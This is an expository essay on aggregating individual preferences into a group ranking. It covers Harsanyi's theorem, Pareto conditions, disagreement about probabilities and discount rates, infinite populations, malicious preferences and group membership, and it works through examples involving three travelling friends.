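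Pareto indifference alone is much weaker when people cannot compare some options than when their preferences are complete. It allows society to use two utilities from the same person's set, one with a positive weight and the other with a negative weight. Danan and colleagues give an example in which the two members are never both indifferent between different lotteries, so the condition never applies and society can rank lotteries however it likes.

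A society can be more or less decisive than its members. Suppose Ben is no longer sure how much he would enjoy A, and his value for it could be anything from 0.6 to 1. Ben and Chloe together could fix his value at 0.8, weight the two of them equally and rank every option, even though Ben alone cannot. Conversely, people who can each rank every option may form a society that ranks two options only when they all agree on the order.

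The theorem allows some weights to be zero because it doesn't use the strict clause. The conditions on cones also apply to undecided members, and the strict clause then has its usual effect. Any utility in the interior of the sum of two cones is the sum of an interior utility from each, so the union of two coalitions always has at least one utility that gives both of them positive weight. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2019), in *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness*, also drop continuity and find the same pattern. Pareto indifference makes society's ranking a linear function of the individual rankings, and stronger Pareto conditions correspond to stronger positivity requirements.

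### When nobody can decide

Suppose Ben has a twin brother with the same doubts about A. Neither twin can compare a trip to A with a 70% chance of P, since A might be worth 0.6 or 1. The first clause of strong Pareto allows the pair to value A at 0.8 and choose it, although neither twin thinks A is at least as good as the alternative.

Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, propose a principle that forbids this:

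$$x \not\succsim_i y \text{ for all } i \;\Rightarrow\; x \not\succsim_G y.$$

If no member finds x at least as good as y, the group must not either. Neither twin can compare x and y, so applying this principle in both directions means the pair can't compare them either. The principle also applies when some members strictly prefer y and the rest can't compare the two options. The ordinary Pareto conditions don't cover that case, but the group still must not find x at least as good as y, because no member does.

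The theorem assumes that some outcome ranks strictly above another under every possible utility of every member. The principle then holds exactly when, however one utility is chosen from each member's set, the group's set contains a weighted sum of the chosen utilities, with no negative weights and at least one positive. This complements Danan and colleagues' result, in which the first clause of strong Pareto requires every utility in the group's set to come from some combination of the members' utilities. The new principle instead requires every combination to contribute to some utility in the group's set.

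A utility that all members consider possible must therefore remain possible for the group. If the group obeys both principles and all members have the same set of utilities, the group has that set too. Kurata and Nakamura regard this as an advantage over the ordinary Pareto principle, which lets a planner discard doubts that everyone shares. It is an advantage if the twins can postpone the trip and find out more about A. If they must book today, they will need something other than their joint preference to make the choice.

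The new principle does not protect members from being ignored. If Chloe joins the twins and the party copies Ben's preference, including his doubts, the party obeys both principles even though Chloe's weight is zero throughout, and only the strict clause rules this out.

These results are about people who are unsure what they want but agree on the probabilities. When people are unsure of the probabilities themselves, Kurata and Nakamura (2025) show in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* that the principle usually forces the group to adopt a single member's tastes, even if all members consider the same probabilities possible. The principle treats two people as agreeing when neither ranks the status quo at least as high as a reform, even if they have opposite tastes and each relies on the probabilities that make the reform look good for them.

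## Which changes of assumption break the result?

Several changes of assumption can leave a group following a single member. One is to let members disagree about probabilities, and another is to add an axiom such as Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives. The theorems about extended Pareto don't assume this axiom, and relative utilitarianism requires weakening it.

### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

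Paul Samuelson conjectured that Arrow's impossibility theorem would still hold if individuals and society had vN-M preferences, which carry more information than plain rankings of outcomes. Schmeidler and Kalai (1977), in *Aggregation Procedure for Cardinal Preferences*, proved the conjecture with an added continuity axiom and showed that it fails without one. Hylland (1980) commented on their theorem in the same journal.

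Continuity here means that if the group strictly prefers B to A, a small enough change in anyone's utilities does not overturn that preference. Under strong Pareto, it takes only a few steps to show that continuity conflicts with independence. Suppose Ana is indifferent between A and B, Ben prefers A and Chloe prefers B. By independence, the group ranks A and B the same way in every profile with these three rankings, however strong the preferences are.

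Now let Ben's preference for A shrink until he is indifferent. Only Chloe then has a preference, so the party must prefer B by strong Pareto. By continuity, it must already prefer B when Ben's preference is slight enough, and by independence it must then prefer B however strongly Ben prefers A. But the same reasoning, with Chloe's preference shrinking instead, shows that the party must prefer A. So no rule satisfies strong Pareto, independence and continuity together. Replacing strong Pareto with weak Pareto permits a dictator, because a party that always copied Ben would satisfy weak Pareto, independence and continuity.

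Dropping continuity allows some exceptions, at least if independence covers only outcomes and not lotteries. Ben and Chloe could agree that Ben's weight will always be large enough for him to win any disagreement about two outcomes. With their usual preferences, a weight of 2 for Ben and 1 for Chloe is enough, and the totals are 3 for P, 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for N. If Ben's value for A fell to 0.001, his weight would have to exceed 1,000. If it fell to 0, he would be indifferent between A and B, and Chloe's preference for B would decide.

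This rule gives Chloe a positive weight in every profile, and her preference prevails in some comparisons between lotteries. For example, with weights of 2 and 1, the pair prefers a 40% chance of P to a 45% chance of A, although Ben prefers the 45% chance of A. But when the pair compares two outcomes, her preference prevails only if Ben shares it or is indifferent.

A rule that obeys strong Pareto in every profile must give up either independence or continuity, and the usual weighted sums give up independence. If Ben and Chloe have equal weights on the scale from N to P, the group is indifferent between A and B. If Ben's value for A falls to 0.5, the group prefers B, even though Ben and Chloe each rank A and B as before. This conflict doesn't arise in Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi's main theorem, which concerns a single profile and so involves no comparison between profiles.

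### Different probabilities

So far everyone has accepted the same probabilities. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) describes two people, Ann and Bill, who don't. Each has one dollar. Ann thinks the probability that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year is 2/3, and Bill thinks it is 1/3. Each cares only about their own money and is risk-neutral.

They can bet their dollars on the price. Ann takes both if it is above $100, and Bill takes both if it isn't. Each expects to end up with 2/3 × $2, or about $1.33, so both prefer the bet. But if the true probability that the price is above $100 is p, Ann's expected holding is 2p dollars and Bill's is 2 − 2p. These add up to 2 whatever p is, so no single probability makes the bet attractive to both.

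Strong Pareto nevertheless requires the pair to prefer the bet. It also imposes further requirements that the pair can't meet. Let the pair give Ann's money weight a and Bill's weight b, and let q be the pair's own probability that the price will be above $100. Consider two side bets with an outsider:

| | Price above $100 | Price $100 or less | Who is indifferent | What the pair's indifference requires |
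|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann alone bets | Ann gains $0.50 | Ann loses $1 | Both | q = 2/3, or a = 0 |
| Bill alone bets | Bill gains $1 | Bill loses $0.50 | Both | q = 1/3, or b = 0 |

In the first bet, Ann's expected gain is 2/3 × 0.50 − 1/3 × 1 = 0, and Bill has no stake. The pair must be indifferent too, so a(0.5q − (1 − q)) = 0, which means that either Ann's weight is zero or q = 2/3. By the same reasoning, the second bet implies that either Bill's weight is zero or q = 1/3. Since q can't be both 2/3 and 1/3, one of the weights must be zero. If it is Bill's, the pair adopts both Ann's tastes and her probabilities. This satisfies Pareto indifference, but strong Pareto rules out even this dictatorship, because the pair would be indifferent to a gift to Bill that did not affect Ann, which violates the strict clause.

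Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs*, had also derived a dictator, but in a different way. They considered procedures in which the group's beliefs depend only on the members' beliefs and its utilities only on their utilities. If such a procedure keeps any belief that all members share and always leads to Pareto-optimal decisions, the group's beliefs must be those of one member.

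*Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (Mongin 1995) considers a single profile, as the theorem about positive weights does. Under the weaker Pareto conditions and some technical restrictions, the only solutions are dictatorial, and under strong Pareto there is no solution. Nontrivial solutions may exist if the members' utilities or beliefs are not independent.

Mongin's *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* considers a version in which the members and the group may each have their own probabilities. If they all maximise expected utility and the members' utilities satisfy independent prospects, the group can obey strong Pareto only if all the members have the same probabilities. The common probabilities we assumed at the start are therefore necessary for a group of this kind, not just a simplification.

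The weights stay positive if the group no longer needs a single probability. Ann and Bill could add up their expected utilities, each calculated with that person's own probabilities. This sum obeys strong Pareto and satisfies the vN-M axioms. But if the oil price is high, a dollar for Ann is worth 2/3 to the pair and a dollar for Bill is worth 1/3. If the price is low, the values are reversed. The pair would therefore prefer Ann to have the money when the price is high and Bill to have it when the price is low, although neither person's enjoyment of money depends on the price of oil.

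Mongin finds this solution too easy. If the value of an outcome may depend on the state of the world, we can no longer infer the group's probabilities from its choices, as with the traveller whose tastes depended on the weather. He then tries a theory that recovers the probabilities using the preferences people would have if the probabilities were given. The impossibility returns for any set of states in which the members' tastes are diverse enough.

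#### Limiting Pareto to shared beliefs

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, blame the Pareto condition instead. In their example, two gentlemen agree to fight a duel. Each assigns utility 1 to winning, 0 to no duel and −5 to losing, and each believes he has an 85% chance of winning. The duel's expected utility is 0.85 − 0.75 = 0.10 for each man, so both prefer to fight. They agree because their disagreement about who ought to survive cancels out their disagreement about who will. If society assigned each man a 50% chance of winning, the duel's expected utility would be −2 for each.

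Their restricted Pareto condition applies only to options for which everyone agrees on the probability of every outcome. Call these lotteries, as before. For all lotteries x and y,

$$x \sim_i y \text{ for all } i \;\Rightarrow\; x \sim_G y.$$

In a setting rich enough to contain events of every probability, they prove that this condition holds exactly when

$$u_G = \sum_i a_i\,u_i + c, \qquad p_G = \sum_i v_i\,p_i, \qquad \sum_i v_i = 1.$$

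The first formula is Harsanyi's theorem, applied to the lotteries. The second is more surprising, because the condition covers only events on whose probabilities everyone agrees. The proof starts with an event E to which everyone gives probability 1/2. Let x and y be two outcomes that the group does not find equally good. Each member is indifferent between getting x if E happens and y otherwise, and getting the reverse. The group must therefore be indifferent too, so it must also give E probability 1/2. A geometric argument extends this to every event and shows that the group's probability is a linear function of the members' probabilities.

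The utilities and the beliefs have separate weights. A committee could weigh everyone's interests equally but rely mainly on its best forecaster. For Ann and Bill, the advantage of the bet over keeping their dollars becomes

$$(2q - 1)(a - b),$$

so a pair that counts their money equally is indifferent to the bet whatever it believes.

The restricted Pareto condition doesn't by itself make any weight positive, and it allows dictators. Gilboa and colleagues note that stronger conditions from earlier work carry over directly. If we apply strong Pareto to the lotteries, all the utilities can have positive weights, as in the original theorem. Restricting Pareto therefore seems the best way to keep the result when people disagree about facts, although it lets the group reject a bet that every member wants.

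The 2013 article about Ann and Bill restricts Pareto less severely and doesn't construct a complete ranking for the group. It says that one option dominates another if everyone affected prefers it and would also prefer it under some shared belief, which nobody needs to hold. The oil bet fails this test, but a risky start-up can pass it. Suppose a founder who gives her company a 90% chance of success wants to avoid risking $1 million of her own, and an investor who gives it only a 30% chance supplies the money in return for half the profit. If success would bring a profit of $10 million, the investor expects to gain 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 1 = $0.8 million. The deal would suit both of them at either probability.

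When evidence arrives, averaging beliefs before updating gives a different result from averaging them afterwards. Suppose Ann and Bill learn something that is twice as likely if the price will be above $100 as if it won't. By Bayes' rule, Ann's probability rises from 2/3 to 4/5 and Bill's from 1/3 to 1/2, so their average is 0.65. But updating their original average of 1/2 gives 2/3. Taking the geometric mean of their odds avoids the conflict. The odds are 2 and 1/2 before the evidence, with a geometric mean of 1, and 4 and 1 after it, with a geometric mean of 2, which corresponds to a probability of 2/3. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, proves that a group which maximises expected utility and updates by Bayes' rule must combine beliefs geometrically, given weak Pareto-type and continuity conditions. It still combines utilities linearly.

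### Different discount rates

People can agree on every probability and still differ in how much they care about the future. In *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, Pitis (2023) raises this problem for artificial agents that serve several people or objectives, such as a household robot working for a couple. Designers usually give such an agent a reward function, and the agent maximises the discounted sum of its rewards. A reward is Markovian if it depends only on the current situation and action, not on earlier ones.

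Pitis's example is an agent that chooses each day between work and play. Play is worth 0.5 on the day, and each day of delay halves its value. Work is worth 0.3, and each day of delay reduces its value by only a tenth. Adding the two objectives with equal weights gives these totals:

| Plan | Total value |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
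| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |

The agent plays today and intends to work from tomorrow. But the next day it faces the same table, so it plays and puts off work again. It ends up always playing, which is the worst of the four plans.

Dynamic consistency rules this out by requiring today's preferences about tomorrow to match the preferences the agent will have tomorrow. Pitis proves that it conflicts with constant nonzero weights whenever the discount factors differ. If $V_i$ is the value of a plan for objective i, $R_i$ today's reward and $V_i'$ the value from tomorrow on, then

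$$V_i = R_i + \gamma_i V_i',$$

where $\gamma_i$ is the discount factor. A consistent agent needs a factor γ of its own that plays the same role for the weighted sum. Now change the plan so that the first objective's value from tomorrow on rises by 1 and nothing else changes. In today's weighted sum, this is worth $w_1\gamma_1$. By the agent's own formula, it is worth $\gamma w_1$. So γ must equal $\gamma_1$ unless $w_1$ is zero. The same argument for the second objective gives $\gamma = \gamma_2$. Ann and Bill's probabilities caused the same trouble, since each person with a nonzero weight forced the pair to adopt that person's number.

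We can keep the weights positive here by letting them change over time. After each day, the agent multiplies each weight by that objective's discount factor. If both weights start at 1, then after a day the weight is 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Playing once more before starting work is now worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.68, while starting work immediately is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, so the agent keeps to its plan. Its rewards are no longer Markovian, because the value of playing depends on how long ago the agent started, but the agent only needs to remember one number for each objective, not its whole history.

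Under this rule, each objective always keeps a positive weight, but the ratios between the weights change. After ten days, play has less than 0.3% of the weight of work. If the objectives are two people, the more patient one gradually gets nearly all the weight, even though neither has changed their mind. The initial preferences also determine everything that follows, which Pitis considers a strong argument against full consistency over long periods. He proposes mixing the inherited weights with fresh ones at every step. In a variant of the example, the agent gradually comes to value an occasional day off. Keeping 90% of the inherited weights at each step then gives the first day's decision maker 3.105 out of a possible 3.200, and later lets the agent play every tenth day.

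### Infinitely many people, or no continuity

An infinite series of generations creates another difficulty. Suppose all of them could gain 1 unit of utility at once. The value of this to the group must be at least the total weight of any finite number of generations, since the others gain too. If that value is an ordinary number, the weights must have a finite sum, so they can all be positive but can't all be equal. With weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the first ten generations have all but 1/1,024 of the total. Pitis concludes that with bounded utilities, strong Pareto leaves a finite number of early generations in control, even though every later one has a positive weight.

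If there are more people than a sequence could list, such as one for each point on a line, giving everyone a positive weight makes the total infinite, even if the weights are unequal. This is because, for some whole number k, infinitely many people must have weights above 1/k.

Having infinitely many possible members causes no problem as long as we rank options only for finite coalitions, as Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi do. Everyone could then have a weight of 1. The problem arises when we also need a ranking for an infinite population.

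McCarthy and colleagues drop the continuity and completeness axioms, and cover infinite populations, by making a utility a list of numbers, or several such lists, instead of a single number. Two lists are compared like words in a dictionary, by the first entry where they differ. If a preference is incomplete, one option is at least as good as another only if it is at least as good on every list.

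The group's ranking is then a linear function L of everyone's utilities taken together. Under strong Pareto and Pareto indifference, L can be chosen to be strictly positive, which means that

$$v > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; L(v) > 0,$$

where v > 0 means that the change v is bad for nobody and good for somebody. With ordinary utilities and a finite population, this says only that all the weights are above zero. In the general case it says less about how much a person counts.

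Take the pair of Ana and Ben who follow Ben and consult Ana only when he is indifferent. Their utility for an option is the list $(u_{\text{Ben}}, u_{\text{Ana}})$, which we can write as a sum:

$$(1, 0)\,u_{\text{Ben}} + (0, 1)\,u_{\text{Ana}}.$$

Ana's weight is the list (0, 1), which is positive because its first nonzero entry is positive, but no multiple of it is as large as Ben's weight. McCarthy and colleagues show that something similar holds for every finite population whose members can each rank all the options. The group's utility is a sum of terms, one representing each person's preference. Without continuity, strong Pareto still ensures that everyone's preference counts, but no longer that a large gain for Ana can outweigh a tiny loss for Ben.

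In an infinite population, L may not be a weighted sum of individual gains. Suppose a group values a change by weighting the first person's gain by 1/2, the second's by 1/4 and so on, then adding the average gain over the whole sequence of people. This obeys strong Pareto, because whenever someone gains and nobody loses, the weighted sum rises and the average does not fall. If every second person gains 1, starting with the second, the weighted sum is 1/4 + 1/16 + …, or 1/3, and the average adds 1/2. More than half of the total therefore comes from the average, which no single person's gain can change and which a list of individual weights would leave out.

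### Pareto with a margin of error

Even with finitely many people and ordinary utilities, a real group may not obey Pareto exactly. For a group that violates the first clause of strong Pareto by at most ε, Nascimento's bound of ε/2 allows some weights to be zero. To make them positive, he adds a version of the strict clause. If everyone finds x at least as good as y and someone strictly prefers it, then

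$$u_G(x) > u_G(y) - \varepsilon.$$

With finitely many outcomes, both clauses hold exactly when the group's utility is within ε/2 of a weighted sum in which every weight is positive. This differs from the original guarantee because the positive weights belong to the nearby sum, and the group's own preference can be quite different from the one that sum represents.

Suppose the pair of Ana and Ben uses the utility

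$$u_{\text{Ben}} - 0.01\,u_{\text{Ana}}.$$

The pair values A at 1 and P at 0.99, so it prefers A, although Ben is indifferent and Ana prefers P. Whenever Ben is indifferent, the pair's preference works slightly against Ana. But its violations of Pareto never exceed 0.01, so it passes both clauses with a margin of 0.02. A sum that gives Ben a weight of 1 and Ana a weight of 0.005, plus a suitable constant, is close enough to the pair's values. So approximate Pareto still lets the pair thwart Ana when Ben is indifferent, but it limits how much the pair can give up to do so, here to 2% of the distance from N to P for Ben.

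When the set of options is curved, the two clauses don't guarantee that any sum with positive weights comes close to the group's utility. Nascimento gives an example with one member, in which the margin ε is 1 and the group's utilities also span 1. The options form a quarter of a disc. Along its edge, one change raises the member's utility by 0.1 and lowers the group's by 0.995, and another raises the member's by 0.01 and lowers the group's by 0.99995. The group's loss stays below 1 whenever the member gains, so the strict clause holds. But any positive weight for the member, however small, moves the sum too far from the group's utility. Chloe's weight had to be zero for the same reason when she and Ben divided something along a curved boundary.

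He fixes this with a stronger condition on whole sequences of comparisons, which rules out approaching the margin in this way. For any set of options, the condition holds exactly when there is a nearby sum with positive weights. He admits that showing a violation would typically take infinitely many comparisons.

Allowing a margin of error also weakens the impossibility result about beliefs. Suppose everyone's tastes are within ε/2 of the first member's, on a common scale. Nascimento shows that an average of the members' expected utilities is then within ε/2 of the expected utility calculated from the first member's tastes and an average of everyone's probabilities. So the group's beliefs don't have to come from one member, even where an exact Pareto condition would require it. This could help a panel of experts who want nearly the same thing but disagree about the facts. It does little for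 Ann and Bill, whose tastes are too far apart because each wants the other's dollar.

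## Should every member count?

For a fixed, finite group, only the strict clause of extended Pareto rules out a weight of zero. *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (2017) points out that Pareto indifference alone would even let a group give everyone weight zero and be indifferent between all options. So the case for counting every member depends largely on whether the strict clause is a reasonable requirement.

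Ana and Ben are enough to show the case for it. Ben likes P and A equally, and Ana prefers P. If the pair is indifferent, they may well book A, and Ana then misses a trip that would have been better for her and no worse for Ben. No fact about either of them could justify that. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk describe the Pareto principle, including its strict clause, as an expression of ethical individualism. On this view, a group's ranking depends only on its members' evaluations, not on what Harsanyi called "the separate interests of a superindividual state".

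Stated this way, the strict clause requires almost nothing of Ben. Ana can sometimes get her way against his preference because of the continuity axiom, so someone who wants her only to break ties should drop that axiom and keep the strict clause.

### Malicious preferences

Suppose thirteen people would enjoy seeing a fourteenth humiliated. Each of them would gain 0.05 on some common scale, and the victim would lose 0.6. With equal weights, the group prefers the humiliation, because the total gain of 0.65 exceeds the loss of 0.6. Giving the spectators smaller positive weights only raises the number of spectators needed for the group to prefer it.

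Harsanyi did not accept such results. He excluded antisocial preferences from social utility and, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, all "external preferences", roughly preferences about what other people get. But he lacked a test for which preferences to exclude. In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour* he complained that the philosopher Leonard Nelson, who wanted to disregard illegitimate interests, had offered no clear criterion for them, and then left the problem for another occasion himself.

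The theorem still holds mathematically if we filter each person's preferences first, as long as the filtered preferences are still vN-M preferences and the coalitions obey extended Pareto with respect to them. The same proof then gives every filtered utility a positive weight. But if all of someone's preferences are malicious, the filter leaves that person indifferent to everything. Their utility is then constant, so its positive weight has no more influence on the group preference than a zero weight would.

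Mori (2026), in *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences*, works out one such filter in detail. A social outcome x lists a separate outcome $x_i$ for each person, and $x_{-i}$ stands for everyone else's outcomes. People may care about each other's outcomes, but Mori assumes that nobody cares how their own outcome correlates with those of others. A person's utility then splits into a self-regarding part and an other-regarding part:

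$$u_i(x) = u_{i,i}(x_i) + u_{i,-i}(x_{-i}).$$

In place of Pareto, Mori requires individual sovereignty. If two lotteries differ only in what happens to i, the group must rank them as i does, even if others mind. A group that respects sovereignty can't make a passenger wear a seatbelt when only the passenger is at risk. Mori proves that this condition holds exactly when

$$u_G(x) = \sum_i a_i\,u_{i,i}(x_i), \qquad a_i > 0.$$

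If two lotteries give person i the same chances and everyone else the same joint chances, and differ only in how i's outcome is correlated with the others' outcomes, then person i is indifferent between them, so the group must be too. The value to the group of a change in i's outcome therefore can't depend on what the others have, which makes the group's utility a sum of one function for each person. By sovereignty, person i's function must rank lotteries over i's outcomes as i does, so it is a positive multiple of $u_{i,i}$ plus a constant.

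If only self-regarding utilities count, the weights are positive and the thirteen spectators no longer matter, since nothing happens to them. But Pareto fails for people's full preferences. Suppose Ben and Chloe each gain 1 from gambling and lose 2 from knowing that the other gambles. Each gets −1 if both gamble and 0 if neither does, so both prefer that neither gambles. But their self-regarding utilities add up to 2 if both gamble and 0 if neither does, so the pair's group preference is for both to gamble. Mori accepts this and gives up even weak Pareto. This filtering keeps the weighted sum but abandons the principle from which Harsanyi derived it.

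It also removes kindness along with spite. There is an argument for that. If half of Ben's utility is his own interest b and half is Chloe's interest c, adding their full utilities gives

$$(0.5b + 0.5c) + c = 0.5b + 1.5c,$$

and Ben's interest counts for a third of Chloe's because he is generous. Mori cites the economist Paul Milgrom's objection to this sort of double counting. Mori also notes a result by Eden and Piacquadio that runs the other way: if a group obeys Pareto for full preferences, their other-regarding parts determine its ranking almost completely.

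Members' concern for others can still help set the weights. In Mori's second theorem, the ratio between two people's weights is the geometric mean of the ratios that the members would use. If Ana, Ben and Chloe would give Ben 1, 4 and 2 times Chloe's weight, respectively, the group gives him twice her weight, because the cube root of 1 × 4 × 2 is 2. But the theorem assumes that every member gives every other member's interests some positive weight, so it doesn't apply to a group with a spiteful member.

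A group might instead make exceptions to Pareto only where little is at stake. Nascimento's bound implies that the group's preference would then stay close to a weighted sum of everyone's actual utilities. But these exceptions would rarely cover cases of cruelty, where more is usually at stake.

### An incompetent expert

Three doctors on a panel rate treatments from 0 to 1. Two are good at it. The third copies a colleague's ratings and adds random errors, so his ratings give the panel no new information, and the best weight for them is zero.

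The harm from giving the third doctor a positive weight depends on how large the weight is. Suppose the good doctors have a weight of 1 each and the third has a weight of w. If both good doctors rate one treatment at 0.80 and another at 0.79, while the third rates them at 0 and 1, the panel chooses the worse treatment as soon as w exceeds 0.02. In general, his influence can lower the good doctors' total rating of the chosen treatment by at most w. A tiny weight therefore does almost no harm, but this doesn't justify giving him one.

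A better reply is that the defence of the strict clause doesn't apply to this panel. Ana's preference for P should settle the matter when Ben doesn't care, because she is going on the trip. The third doctor won't take the medicine, so his rating is evidence about somebody else's interests, and such evidence can be worthless. Where a member has both interests and opinions, the group can count the interests and ignore the opinions, since Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler's theorem gives them separate weights.

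Harsanyi makes a similar separation within one person. In his example, Ron has pneumonia and wants medicine B, although only medicine A would help him. Harsanyi sets aside this mistaken preference and gives full weight to Ron's informed preference for A, the one Ron would have if he knew and used all the relevant facts.

Heath (1988), in *Von Neumann/Morgenstern Decision Making and Harsanyi's Theory of Justice*, thinks that Harsanyi contradicts his own starting point. Harsanyi asks an impartial observer to judge consequences by the attitudes of the people concerned, but also to set aside preferences that come from rashness or strong excitement. Heath argues that the observer can't sort preferences into true and false ones without applying their own standards, and asks whether society would then force people to buy insurance or see a dentist twice a year.

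Harsanyi concedes part of this in his notes. Whoever works out Ron's informed preference has to rely on their own information, so different observers may reach different answers. He also accepts coercion only to prevent utterly intolerable damage to the person or serious damage to innocent bystanders. Heath's charge is convincing about odd tastes, such as refusing a very good price for one's land, but much weaker against the treatment of Ron, who wants to get well and is wrong only about the means.

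### A prize or a fair coin

According to *On the fair division of a random object* (2019), the economic literature on fairness under uncertainty began with a paradox that Peter Diamond published in 1967. Suppose that, of the three friends, Ben wants to go to A, Chloe wants to go to B, and Ana doesn't mind which. With equal weights on the scale from N to P, the party values going to A for certain at 1. It values a coin toss between A and B at 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so it is indifferent between the two. Diamond thought that the toss was fairer, because it gives both Ben and Chloe a chance of getting what they want.

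A sum can't reflect this, because expectation is linear. *Fair Division of Lotteries* (2026) uses this to show that total welfare is the same whether we add up people's expected utilities or take the expected value of their total utility. A sum also doesn't protect anyone after the coin has landed. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) says Harsanyi's approach treats equals equally beforehand but guarantees nothing against extreme inequality afterwards.

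The strict clause doesn't cause this problem. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk list Diamond among those who reject the independence axiom, under which a mixture of two equally good trips can't be better than either. But if the party rejects the axiom and prefers the toss, then once the coin lands on A it again faces a certain trip to A, and by the same reasoning it should toss again. It can avoid this by treating "A after a fair toss" and "A because Ben said so" as different outcomes. If Chloe minds being overruled without a chance, her utilities will then reflect that, and the sum will be higher for the toss. But the toss seems fairer even if she doesn't mind, and in that case no weighted sum of the friends' utilities can be higher for the toss.

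Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey (2024), in *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis*, agree with Diamond. They combine people's choices instead of their utilities. A member's weight is the probability that the group does what that member would choose, and the weights add up to 1, so everyone with a positive weight has some chance of deciding. With equal weights, Ben and Chloe go to A half the time and to B the other half.

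Their rule also avoids the problem of scales. Suppose 90% of one population and 30% of another, equally large, like a policy, and everyone else dislikes it. If everyone's preference is equally strong, total utility is higher with the policy. If we multiply the second population's utilities by three, total utility is lower with the policy, although the rescaling doesn't change anyone's choices. The random rule adopts the policy with probability 0.6 in both cases.

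Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey derive the rule from a Pareto condition on choices. Under this condition, however the options on a menu are scored, the group's choices must have an expected score of at least θ if every member's own choices would. This differs from Harsanyi's Pareto condition, and it can leave every member worse off. Suppose there is a fourth place that Ben and Chloe both value at 0.9. Neither would choose it, so the random rule never does, and each of them expects 0.5, although both would rather go to the fourth place for certain.

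Their second complaint is about averages. Economists often judge a price change by its compensating variation, the amount of money one could take from a consumer after the change and leave them as well off as before. Suppose a change is worth $20 to each of 40 people and costs each of 60 others $10. On average people gain $2, but the median person loses $10. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey recommend looking at the median as well, and they derive the median from their random rule. When everyone has an equal chance of deciding, it is the payment at which the rule is equally likely to choose or refuse the change.

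The median, however, conflicts with Pareto once we consider lotteries. Suppose three price changes are each worth $3 to one of three people and cost the other two $1 each, with a different person gaining each time. The median gain is negative for all three changes. But a lottery that picks one at random gives each person an average gain of about $0.33, so if they are risk-neutral, they all prefer it to no change. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey prove a general result of this kind. The median is therefore a useful warning sign for inequality in money, but a group that ranked lotteries by it would sometimes act against everyone's wishes.

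### Who else is present

Extended Pareto fixes the ratio between Ben's weight and Chloe's in every coalition that contains them both. This seems wrong if, for example, Ana and Ben share a house, Chloe lives alone, and the three have agreed that each household counts equally. Ben and Chloe each have a weight of 1 when Ana is not in the coalition. When she joins, she and Ben have 1/2 each and Chloe still has 1.

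This breaks the rule, because Ben and Chloe as a pair are indifferent between A and B, and so is Ana, but the three together value A at 1/2 and B at 1, so they go to B. Ben had an even chance of the trip he wanted, and he loses it when Ana joins, even though she doesn't care which of the two places they visit.

The friends could fix this by using the weights 1/2, 1/2 and 1 in every coalition, but then Ben counts for half as much as Chloe even when Ana is away. Dhillon interprets the pair's ranking as the one the party would have if Ana were indifferent to everything. The fixed weights make sense on that interpretation, because Ana still belongs to the household. If Ben and Chloe are actually travelling without her, the household rule seems better, and extended Pareto is too strong a requirement.

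Fleming's version of separability, which makes a choice depend only on the people it affects, supports the other side. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk report his argument that this lets us choose without knowing about people we can't affect, such as Martians. They also connect separability with the "Egyptology" objection to average utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise average well-being. On that view, whether it is good to have a child can depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived.

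Separability allows other people's presence to affect someone's utility. Fleming and Harsanyi both stressed that a person may be worse off because others have become richer, even if their own income stays the same. So if Chloe enjoys B less when Ana comes, "B with Ana" and "B without Ana" are different outcomes with different utilities for her, and her weight can stay the same.

### Who belongs to the group?

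The theorem applies to a given list of members and doesn't determine who belongs on it. Suppose a hundred people form a group, and someone whose preferences are the exact opposite of the group's asks to join. Once he joins, as with Fay, no change can benefit some members without harming others. The Pareto conditions still allow the group to prefer changes that harm some members. He would bring the group to a standstill if it acted only on changes to which nobody objects, but the conditions don't require that.

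The spoiler loses every time if he has an ordinary weight. If he opposes each change as strongly as the average member favours it, he wins only if his weight is more than a hundred times an ordinary member's.

A more elusive spoiler wants the opposite of whatever the enlarged group decides, with his own vote included. His preference then depends on the group's, which in turn depends on his. If S is the sum of the hundred members' utilities, his weight is w and his utility is $-u_G$, then

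$$u_G = S - w\,u_G, \qquad \text{so} \qquad u_G = \frac{S}{1 + w}.$$

The group again ranks everything as the hundred do, however large his weight is. It can let him count without giving up anything.

It seems better for a group to include everyone its decision affects. Some would still exclude the spoiler, on the grounds that a group is an alliance for mutual benefit and has no reason to admit someone whom all its successes harm. But that test would also exclude a family whose house stands where everyone else wants a road, and people not yet born, who can offer an alliance nothing. If "affects" is read widely, the spoiler and the thirteen spectators belong, since they care about the result. A narrow reading covers only people whose own lives would change, and somebody then has to separate those effects from mere likes and dislikes, which is the problem Harsanyi left open.

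The choice of members matters because leaving someone out has the same effect as giving them a weight of zero. As long as Ana and Ben decide as a pair, Ben can't ignore her wishes. But he could declare the decision his alone and still take her along. Extended Pareto would allow this, because it protects Ana only in coalitions that include her.
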